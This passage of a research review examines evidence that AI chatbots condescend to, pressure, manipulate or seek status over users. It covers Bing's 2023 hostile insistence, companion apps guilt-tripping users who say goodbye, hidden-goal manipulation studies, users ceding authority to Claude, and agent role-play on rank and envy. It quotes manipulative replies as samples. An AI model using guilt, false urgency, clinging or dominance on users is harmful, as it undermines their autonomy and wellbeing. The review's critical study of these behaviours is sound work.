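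However, adapting to the user doesn't always help. People in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) judged 54.6% of personalised replies no better than generic ones. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that users whose messages were poorly organised or had a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. If somebody asks a chatbot to write a job application because their English is poor, a reply that matches their English won't help them.

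An example makes the difference clearer. Suppose a woman mentions that she left school at fifteen and asks what it means that her loan has a variable rate. A chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "The interest rate can go up or down, so your payments can change. Your contract should say when." | Uses plain words and answers the question |
| "A loan is money that you borrow and have to pay back." | Explains something she obviously knows |
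| "Don't worry about the details. Just pay on time." | Withholds the answer |
| "That's quite technical for someone with your background." | Treats her schooling as a limit on what she can understand |

Only the first reply teaches well. It changes the wording but keeps the information she needs to manage her loan. An economist would find it a little basic but correct. The other three either leave her without an answer or presume that she couldn't follow one. Claude's reply about ovulation fails in the same way, since it gave Alexei no answer when a simpler one would have been easy to give.

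The reason for simplifying an answer also matters. If a user writes that she has never understood interest rates, there are good grounds for starting with the basics. The age at which she left school is much weaker evidence, because she may have run a business for thirty years since then. A model that simplifies because of a person's schooling, nationality or spelling is relying on a generalization about a group, even if that generalization is often right about the person.

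A single reply pitched too low isn't strong evidence of condescension, because any teacher sometimes misjudges what a student knows. How the model responds to the user's next message is a better test. If she writes that she knows how interest works and wants to see the formula, a model that explains borrowing again instead is talking down to her, unless it has lost track of what she wrote.

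## Do models pressure users?

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users. One of them asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. When the user objected that it was 2023, the chatbot still gave the year as 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty. It then wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology. Other users published similar exchanges. Within days Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, explaining that very long chats could confuse the model.

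This went further than moralising, because the chatbot was trying to make the user give in. Pressure means trying to sway a person by guilt, fear, insistence or claimed authority instead of reasons. To persuade the user by argument, the chatbot would have had to offer something the user could check, such as a cinema listing, which would also have exposed the mistake. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, make a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person can weigh, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason.

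Pressure and manipulation overlap but are distinct. A chatbot that flatters a customer into buying a phone manipulates them without pressure, while one that begs a user to stay is pressuring them openly. Frightening someone isn't always pressure. If a user describes chest pain and the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance immediately, the symptoms justify the fear and urgency.

### Dark patterns

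"Dark patterns" are designs that steer people against their own interests, such as an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, for dark patterns in their replies. The researchers wrote some of the 660 prompts and had language models generate the rest. Each prompt was meant to provoke one of six patterns, and three LLM judges checked each reply for that pattern.

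| Pattern | What it means | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
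| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views at some cost to honesty | 13% |

Models showed dark patterns in 48% of DarkBench conversations on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, since the prompts were adversarial. The category closest to pressure is user retention, but it would count a chatbot that agrees to be somebody's best friend even if it never objected to their leaving. Kran and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't cover nagging or "confirmshaming", which means wording an opt-out button to make the user feel guilty. DarkBench is therefore only a proxy for pressure, and a model could do badly on it without pressuring anyone.

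LLM judges also can't show whether people notice such behaviour. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily objected when a model pretended to have authority, sounded overconfident or pried into private matters. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred a manipulative reply even after recognising the manipulation, because they found the reply comforting or convenient.

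Blunt pressure like Bing's should therefore lead users to complain, but gentler pressure may not. Participants in this study also had a neutral reply for comparison, which real users don't, so they probably noticed more than they would have in ordinary use.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

The clearest evidence of pressure comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Most earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so they gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

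The researchers tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people coded the companion's reply. The paper's abstract uses the phrase "real farewells", but only the replies came from real products.

| App | Replies with emotional manipulation |
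|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31.2%. Flourish's score suggests that companions don't have to behave this way, though one app isn't enough to show that the business model is the reason.

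The coders sorted the 374 manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common (34%) was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer (21%), demanded an answer (20%), hinted at a reason to stay (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). Hinting at a reason to stay, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing", entices users rather than pressuring them as defined here. If we leave out the replies that used it, at least 31.6% of the five apps' replies still contain another tactic.

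That percentage covers only conversations in which the user says goodbye, and many users leave without doing so. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye at similar rates, they would receive a manipulative farewell in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The rate would be higher in long conversations, because people who had exchanged many messages said goodbye more often.

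Some of these replies may also come from how the character was written, not from the app or its model. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will act jealous, and a user who chose him may enjoy being told to stay. But the tactics appeared after only four exchanges with someone who hadn't asked for jealousy.

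To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and got one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages the person then sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
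|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the person's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral farewell did, but the lure worked best and put people off least. The guilt-laden replies didn't seem to work through guilt, because people's ratings of how guilty they felt didn't explain why they kept writing, whereas anger partly did. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one promised to be back after 8 p.m.

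"Please don't leave, I need you!" is also hard to place on the interpersonal circumplex, because begging is submissive in form but still presses the other person to give up what they wanted. Grabbing someone's arm, by contrast, is plainly dominant. A judge that scores only how forceful a message sounds would miss the pressure in begging.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) calls tactics like these "relationship-based" deceptive patterns to stress what the user stands to lose. It also found that AI companions encourage people to keep talking, on platforms that are developing ways to charge for conversation, such as the dialogue limits its participants described. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their rates are weak evidence of how those assistants respond when a user says goodbye.

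### Newer models with a hidden goal

Two studies from 2026 test whether more recent general-purpose models pressure users. In both, the researchers gave the model a goal that the user couldn't see.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with one of two versions of the model or read information cards, and then gave their opinion again. Both versions had the hidden goal of winning participants over. One had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, while the other's instructions didn't mention the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

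An LLM judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including guilt, fear, false urgency, pressure to conform, false promises and maligning other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given a goal but no such instructions. Uninstructed use is probably less common when a user asks an ordinary question, because the model then has no side to argue for.

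The extra manipulation brought little benefit. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other one. People changed their opinions less after conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt. Such appeals may backfire, or the model may have resorted to them when a person was already resisting.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) compared 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o played users who had particular weaknesses and faced a difficult choice, such as how to invest a pension. Each of the 13,000 conversations lasted four turns. GPT-4o also scored 15 kinds of manipulation from 0 to 10, using both the tested model's replies and its private reasoning.

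Flattery averaged more than 3 points. Emotional blackmail, false urgency and faked authority, the tactics closest to pressure, each averaged less than 1. Two others, "doubling down" and "fact denial", never appeared. The Bing chatbot did both when it insisted the year was 2022. Yue and colleagues think safety training now heavily penalises such open confrontation. That is plausible, but their scenarios were mostly about choices with no clearly right answer, so the models had few plain facts to deny. Having a user correct the model when it is wrong would be a better test of whether the Bing behaviour has gone.

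The same study reports that simulated users resisted less when emotional blackmail was stronger (correlation −0.81). Akbulut's real participants showed the opposite pattern for guilt. The result from real people deserves more weight, especially since one model both played the users in *CogManip* and scored their resistance. Simulated users may also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in artificial conversations than in those with people.

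*CogManip* is more informative about the effect of instructions. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue an outcome such as keeping the user talking or making them more dependent, and its emotional blackmail score rose by 0.36 points. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the score fell by 1.03. When GPT-5.4 received the same two kinds of instruction, its simulated users' resistance barely changed. Whether users face pressure therefore depends on both the model and whoever writes its instructions.

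When a chatbot pressures a user, it is often serving the goal of a third party, such as a shop, rather than that of the user or the model's developer. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies shops and other businesses that give their chatbots hidden aims directed at vulnerable customers. Developers train models to rank a business's instructions above the user's, and chatbot plug-ins already run on more than 10,000 websites. If a shop's chatbot warns a worried customer that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't, the chatbot does pressure the customer, but this is mainly evidence about the shop. To learn about the model, researchers would have to compare its behaviour with and without the shop's instructions and check which instructions it refuses.

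### When users hand over control

Users can also give a model control over them without being pressured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers took a random sample of nearly 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that it might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. It also rated four circumstances that could make these risks worse, including "authority projection", in which the user treats the AI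 as a superior. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe risks occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

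Small errors can greatly change a rate this low. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and Opus would have produced about 1,100 cases by wrongly marking 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe. As a check, a person labelled 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating for 74% of them and came within one level for 96%. That is good agreement for a four-level scale, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as precise.

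The 539 conversations grouped under authority projection are the most relevant to dominance. In the largest share, users treated the AI as an expert or mentor and called it "Sensei" or "Maestro". Others addressed it as "Master", "Daddy" or "goddess", and called themselves its servant, pet or property. They asked permission for ordinary things like eating and sleeping, and wrote that the AI knew better than they did. Some of this was role-play, including sexual role-play, in which the user may have been in charge.

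The classifier also picked up many conversations in which users demanded that the AI call *them* "Master". Even the main "Master" group included 15 to 20 cases with phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the AI's own replies. That sounds more like a servant reporting to the user, so fewer people may have submitted to the model than it first appears.

We would also like to know whether the model sought the superior role, accepted it or declined it. The study only partly answers this, because the summaries of authority projection describe mainly what users did. Other parts of the study show all three responses:

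- In one group of conversations about spirituality, the AI often presented itself as a divine guide, which comes close to seeking the role. It also accepted titles such as "goddess" or "mother".
- In several groups about personal decisions, it accepted the role in practice. Users asked what to do, and it replied with complete scripts and orders such as "send this now".
- In a group of users who kept asking for reassurance, it frequently named the habit and so partly declined the role. Some heavily dependent users also avoided other sources of help even though the AI had recommended them.

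The study doesn't report how often the model gave each response when a user offered it authority. The second was probably much more common, since in the study's most common pattern users asked for verdicts or instructions and the model supplied them.

An exchange can score high on dominance even if the model never makes a bid for control. Suppose a user writes, "May I go to bed now, Master?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, sleep well." In Rogers and Farace's coding scheme, the question is a one-down move because it asks the chatbot to take control. After a hundred such turns, the user has given up a good deal of control, yet each of the chatbot's replies would look kind and harmless on its own. A judge that reads one reply at a time will miss this dominance because it is a property of the whole exchange.

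Deferring to someone isn't necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients defer to doctors, and that some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. But among conversations with at least moderate risk, those with stronger authority projection more often contained signs that the user had actually been misled or had acted against their values. The user's trust seems to make the model's mistakes more harmful.

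Users generally don't object at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret. One group of about 50 users had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote, and later made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

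A chatbot can decline authority and still be helpful. If a user asks permission to go to bed, it could answer, "You don't need my permission, but you do sound tired." Answering "Yes, and ask me again tomorrow" would be seeking authority. Researchers could give a model many messages that invite it to take charge, some clearly role-play and others apparently sincere, and count how often it seeks, accepts or declines control. They would need to follow each conversation for several turns, because a model that declines the title "Master" once may still be making decisions for the user later on.

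## Do models seek status, or only respond to it?

A user who calls a chatbot "Master" gives it a rank, and the chatbot may respond by acting like one. Status-seeking would mean trying to gain a rank that nobody has offered. If a researcher tells one model that it is the head chef and another that it is the sous chef, and the head chef starts giving orders, it is responding to its assigned rank. It would look like status-seeking if the researcher had introduced both models only as cooks and one had announced that it would run the kitchen.

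Researchers have tested how models respond to an assigned rank much more thoroughly than whether they seek status. In these studies, models talk to other models, so the results show how a model plays a role, and only indirectly how it treats a user.

### Bosses and subordinates

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) simulated conversations between people of unequal rank. Six models played characters from 14 pairs of occupations, such as principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, or bishop and priest. Each character had a short description, such as a teacher who likes to teach maths creatively. Human annotators thought 96.5% of the paired descriptions differed in status, so the ranks were easy to recognise.

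The researchers looked for four effects known to occur in people. Higher-ranking people tend to say "we" more and "I" less, and lower-ranking people often pick up more of the other person's function words. People also give more weight to what a superior says, and they sometimes carry out a superior's harmful orders.

GPT-4.1 showed the largest difference in pronoun use between roles. "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.32% of its words when it played the subordinate and 1.66% when it played the superior, while "we", "us" and "our" rose from 2.94% as subordinate to 3.66% as superior. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. The two Llama models differed in the same direction, but their use of "I" words changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi model showed no real difference.

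Vijjini and colleagues measured language coordination differently from how Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's team measured it on Wikipedia. They first had principals talk to principals and teachers talk to teachers to find how often each group used eight classes of function words. A principal talking to a teacher then scored a point for each class in which the principal's usage was closer to the teachers' usual rate than to the principals'. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.1 out of 8 as a subordinate and 6.7 as a superior. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported that lower-ranking agents coordinated more, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

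The high scores are also strange. Suppose principals normally use pronouns for 1% of their words and teachers for 4%. The halfway point is 2.5%, so the principal gets a point for going above it and the teacher gets one for going below it. If both settle on the same rate, only one of them can get a point. Across the eight word classes, two speakers who end up talking alike should therefore have scores that add up to 8. Llama's add up to 13.8, so on an average of at least 5.8 classes, the principal must have talked more like a teacher and the teacher more like a principal. People who adapt to each other don't normally swap styles. The researchers took GPT-4.1's scores of 4.0 and 3.9 as weaker coordination, but two speakers with identical styles would get about the same total.

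The results on influence are easier to interpret. In one test, an agent tried to change another agent's mind on a topic such as health or finance. In a second test, an agent asked another for something that models should refuse, which could be as mild as a dirty joke. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt worked, and its judgments matched those of human annotators in roughly 80% of cases. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

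| Model | Persuades as subordinate | Persuades as superior | Unsafe request works as subordinate | Unsafe request works as superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Superiors did better in all twelve comparisons. The exact sizes of the differences are less certain, because the paper gives different persuasion rates for Qwen elsewhere (23.4% and 28.1%). The cause of the persuasion gap is also unclear. Subordinates may have given in more easily, superiors may have argued more confidently, or the judge may have expected subordinates to yield. Giving both ranks the same arguments throughout would separate these possibilities.

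Larger models showed a smaller gap in persuasion. The gap was 6.1 percentage points for the smaller Llama and 1.6 for the larger one, and Qwen and Mistral models followed the same pattern. The effects of rank on persuasion and compliance also shrank slightly as conversations went on. Qwen's persuasion gap fell from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 at turn 15, and its compliance gap fell from 3.4 to 3.2.

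The researchers then told the models to show no such effects. GPT-5's persuasion rates fell to 1.6% for subordinates and 1.8% for superiors. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because persuasion became rare in both roles. The instruction worked less well on pronouns, since GPT-5 still said "we" more often as a superior.

If models treat users in the same way, a user who claims to be the boss may get slightly more compliance than one who doesn't. That would be a safety problem, but the problem would be too much deference.

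### Leaders who don't talk like leaders

The pronoun effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, Deng and Mihalcea (2025) repeated one of the experiments behind Kacewicz's findings with models in place of people. They formed 41 groups of four agents and randomly chose one agent in each group as leader. The agents worked on a ranking task alone and then discussed it for three rounds.

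Deng and Mihalcea tested 14 models with four different role-playing instructions, for 56 combinations. Leaders used "I" words significantly less than the others in only four combinations, and "we" words significantly more in another four. GPT-4o accounted for three of the four "I" results, and GPT-4 for three of the four "we" results. In the Llama 3.1 models, leaders said "I" more than their subordinates did. Giving GPT-4o time to reflect and plan before it spoke made the human pattern disappear.

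Many of the models could identify whether a leader or a subordinate says "I" more often, and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered all six versions of the question correctly. None of the three showed the pattern for "I" in conversation, so training on text about how rank affects speech evidently isn't enough to make a model talk that way.

Llama 3.1 70B showed opposite patterns of pronoun use in the two studies, most likely because an occupation gives a model more information than a title does. A principal speaks for a school, and the training text contains many examples of principals doing so, whereas the leader of four strangers has only the word "leader". If changing the set-up can reverse the pattern, pronouns are a poor guide to whether a model treats itself as the higher-ranking party.

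### The simulated prison

Saying "we" a little more often is a very mild sign of rank. Abuse is closer to dominance, and *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rank could produce it. Its scenario comes from the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended the study early.

In the simulated version, one agent played a guard whose goal was to keep order. The other played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Some guards had instructions to be abusive and others to be respectful, while the prisoners were rebellious or peaceful. In other conversations, neither character had an assigned personality. The researchers tested five open models, but two kept confusing the roles, so the analysis covers 993 conversations from the other three, Llama 3, Command R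 and Orca 2. A classifier then marked toxic messages.

The guard's assigned personality was the best predictor of abuse. Campedelli and colleagues estimate that, compared with a guard assigned no personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points and a respectful one lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points. The prisoner's goal, either yard time or freedom, made hardly any difference.

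They also report that a peaceful prisoner made the guard more toxic, by 7 points, and suggest that submissiveness may invite abuse. The design can't support this because guards without a personality were paired only with prisoners without one, so there is no data on how a peaceful prisoner affects such a guard. The sound comparisons are between whole pairs. The researchers estimate that an abusive guard with a rebellious prisoner produced about 36 points more toxic messages than a pair without personalities, and a respectful guard with a peaceful prisoner about 10 points fewer.

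A share that falls by 10 points must have started at about 10% or higher, so some abuse arose from the roles alone, as Campedelli and colleagues also found when they looked at these conversations directly. However, "prison guard" is a role with a well-known script. Some versions of the prompt mentioned the Stanford experiment or warned of toxic language. Leaving this out made little difference, but a model could easily recognise the situation without the hint. To know whether authority itself brings out abuse, we would want the same test with roles that have a gentler reputation, such as a head nurse and a trainee.

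The two agents also showed little sign of provoking each other. The toxicity of one agent's message rarely predicted the toxicity of the other's reply, and abuse usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined. A guard fighting for control would probably have become harsher when the prisoner resisted. These guards seem instead to have settled on a role at the start.

Anyone who builds a chatbot with some authority, such as one that collects debts or enforces a website's rules, should specify its manner as well as its role. A respectful guard stayed mostly civil even when the prisoner was rebellious.

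### A senior and a junior copy of the same model

Assigning a model an occupation gives it a manner of speaking as well as a rank. In a master's thesis, Barkett tried to isolate rank by giving titles to models that only rated film reviews.

The design comes from expectation states theory, which sociologists developed to explain why hierarchies form so quickly in groups of apparent equals. When people start a shared task, they form expectations about who will contribute most. They often base these expectations on traits such as occupation, gender or military rank, even when those traits are irrelevant to the task. Members who seem promising gain influence because they get more chances to speak and their ideas are received more warmly. Their influence then appears to confirm the original expectations, which sustains the hierarchy.

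In 1972 Joseph Berger and his colleagues tested the theory on members of the US Air Force. Each man believed his partner had a different rank. The two sat apart and judged whether a rectangle contained more black or more white, a nearly impossible task. Each then learned what the other had chosen and could change his answer. The theory predicted that men who thought their partner outranked them would stick to their own answer less often.

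Barkett replaced the rectangles with film reviews. Two models separately rated a review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They were then shown each other's titles and both ratings, and could revise their own. A model counted as deferring if it moved toward its partner's rating by more than 0.01. Each arrangement had about 500 trials.

| Partner of GPT-4.1 nano | Titles | GPT-4.1 nano defers | Partner defers |
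|---|---|---|---|
| Another GPT-4.1 nano | Nano senior, partner junior | 24% | 59% |
| Another GPT-4.1 nano | Equal | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nano senior, partner junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nano junior, partner senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 76% | 75% |

Titles clearly affected how often identical models deferred to each other. Compared with models of equal rank, the junior model deferred 15 percentage points more often and the senior model 18 points less often.

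GPT-3.5 Turbo is the older and weaker of the two models. Making it the senior partner didn't reverse the hierarchy, and both models still deferred in about three-quarters of trials. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh titles, because each model can detect to some extent which of them is more able.

The table doesn't fit this explanation well. If the models had detected which of them was more capable, the weaker one should have deferred more when the titles were equal, but the rates were 78% and 76%. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about equally often under every title, so it may have ignored titles. GPT-4.1 nano deferred less only when it had the senior title.

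The way Barkett counted deference could also explain why mixed pairs deferred so much. Two copies of one model will often give a review the same rating, and then neither can move toward the other. Different models probably disagree more, which gives both more chances to defer. Counting only the trials that began with a disagreement would show whether capability mattered.

The prompts called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and also made clear whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot study that gave only credentials and descriptions of expertise, the gap between the partners was 6 points and not statistically significant. Barkett accepts that the models were mostly following directions about how much weight to give each rating, whereas Berger's airmen had no such directions.

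This experiment measures deference, although Barkett also discusses the dangers of status-seeking in AI systems. The models could only write a number, so they couldn't dispute a title, advertise their skill or do anything else to raise their status. A model that follows instructions and has no preference about rank would produce the same results as one that prefers to be in charge.

### Giving up points to stay ahead

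A test of status-seeking has to give a model something to gain from higher status. One approach tests whether a model will give something up to finish ahead of someone else. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) call this an envy-like preference and test eight models for it, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

In the first of the two scenarios, a model chooses one of four ways to give points to itself and another model. Here are two of the three sets of options. Each cell shows the model's own points, the other's points and the resulting lead.

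| Option | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 7 (lead −2) | 5 and 7 (lead −2) |
| B | 4 and 2 (lead 2) | 4 and 1 (lead 3) |
| C | 1 and −1 (lead 2) | 2 and −2 (lead 4) |
| D | −3 and −5 (lead 2) | −1 and −6 (lead 5) |

A simple formula shows what each choice implies:

value = own points + w × lead

Here w is how much a point of lead is worth to the model, compared with a point of its own. If w is zero, the model should always choose A. In the first set, B beats A if 4 + 2w is greater than 5 − 2w, which means w is greater than ¼. A model that wants both points and a lead should never choose C or D in that set, because they give the same lead as B but fewer points. In the second set, C beats B only if w is greater than 2, and D beats C only if w is greater than 3. Choosing B therefore shows a mild preference for being ahead, while choosing C or D in the second set shows a strong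 one.

Each model chose three times. The researchers first showed it only the options, then told it whether it was leading or trailing and by how much, and finally told it what the other model had supposedly chosen. They made up the other model's moves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time in the first set. Claude described B as good for both sides, with a modest advantage for itself, but B gave the two models only six points between them, while A would have given them twelve. Mistral Small also reliably chose B and justified it as fair. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative, but suspect that Claude's and DeepSeek's ethical language hides a competitive motive. All three made the same choice, so it makes more sense to judge them alike. If they understood the options, each gave up a point to finish ahead.

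Llama 4 Maverick showed the strongest signs of status-seeking. In the second set, it shifted toward options that lowered its own score but lowered the other model's score more, which is hard to explain without a strong preference for being ahead. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to what the other model did, and Grok 3 mini mostly favored options that raised its own score.

Some of the apparent spite may be bad arithmetic. In one example, Qwen3 30B gave up four points by switching from A to C after its opponent made an aggressive move. If it wanted the lead, it could have gained the same one by switching to B and giving up only one point. DeepSeek explained another choice by saying that −3 for itself and −4 for the other model left the other model ahead, although −3 is the higher number. The study's index is also confusing, because one part is called "self-first" but its formula gives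 a higher score to a model that gives up more of its own points.

The game's prompt also sets up a rivalry. It describes a 100-point evaluation, states whether the model is ahead or behind, and then asks if it wants to reconsider. A model could reasonably infer that its task is to win, just as a chess player tries to win without seeking social status. It would be much better evidence of status-seeking if Llama still accepted a loss to reduce another party's points when the prompt mentioned no evaluation or standings.

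In the second scenario, the researchers gave the models four envy questionnaires adapted from ones for people. In one, the model rates how strongly it relates to statements about a named rival, for example that it can hardly stand GPT-5 mini being cleverer. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that the "audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating". Average ratings on this questionnaire ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7.

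These answers sound more like status-seeking than anything else in this field, but the questionnaire supplies both the rival and the emotion. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that models mostly denied being envious when asked directly. The same models suppressed hostile answers when the questions were about a workplace. Gemini, whose answers about GPT-5 mini were furious, was also the most modest of the eight when it compared itself with an imaginary sibling. Because the answers depend so much on wording, the questionnaires show what kind of character a question brings out, but very little about what a model would do to gain status.

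### Who sets the agenda in a village of agents

Simulated societies allow a wider range of behaviour than a game with one opponent and a score, where a model can do little except compete or not compete. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds to test a theory about Chinese rural life. Twelve agents belonged to two clans of six, and the rest had no family. In each round the agents formed communities, made speeches, proposed how they and others should divide their labour, chose their own work and shared what they produced. No agent held office, and no proposal was binding.

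Some agents nevertheless gained more authority than others, and the differences lasted. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' choice of work matched what it had proposed to them. The number of proposals an agent made was the only strong predictor of its authority. The complexity of its speeches and its accumulated wealth did not reliably improve the prediction. Agents therefore seemed to gain influence by setting the agenda, much as the dominant students in Samuel's chat groups called for votes and organised the discussion.

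The measure makes this result look stronger than it is. An agent that makes no proposals to others gets an authority score of zero by definition, so some correlation between proposals and authority is guaranteed. The measure also can't distinguish leading others from predicting what they will do. The villagers soon settled into stable jobs, and an agent that proposed that everyone carry on would score highly even if nobody listened to it.

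The prompts also steered the agents toward manoeuvring, so an agent that schemed was doing what the researchers asked. When planning its next round, each agent was described as a "strategic social agent" with a record of its allies and adversaries, and had to name the agents it would target. It also rated other agents' actions by how much status they conferred and how much power they asserted. The clans were also in place from the start.

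Ji and colleagues also ran the system without the parts that handled emotion, moral judgement and social identity, leaving the agents with ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, and by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers take this as evidence that the social order depends on their architecture and isn't just a habit of the underlying models. That suits their aim of testing a theory of society, but it makes the results harder to read as status-seeking by the models themselves, because much of the authority came from what the researchers had added.

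Even the authority that remained can be explained by helpfulness rather than status-seeking. Someone has to suggest who does what, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to make suggestions. To distinguish the two, we would need to see what an agent does when another agent has already made a good plan.

### Becoming central in a network

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied another form of informal rank, which is how much of a group's communication runs through a given type of agent. They built networks of 100 agents that answered questions together or debated them. The two types of agent differed in underlying model, model size or instructions. When one agent messaged another, the recipient decided how many words, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning to devote to the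 connection.

One type of agent often became much more central than the other. Within a family of models, the stronger version usually attracted more connections, which makes sense for the group. But some instructions made the weaker agents central and left the stronger ones at the edge. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barrier that keeps qualified people out of top jobs. The effect matters in practice because false claims from central agents spread to more of the network.

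As in the village, part of the hierarchy comes from the rules. A program decides which agents meet, and it favors the type that is already prominent. When it picks a recipient, the chance that it picks from type R is

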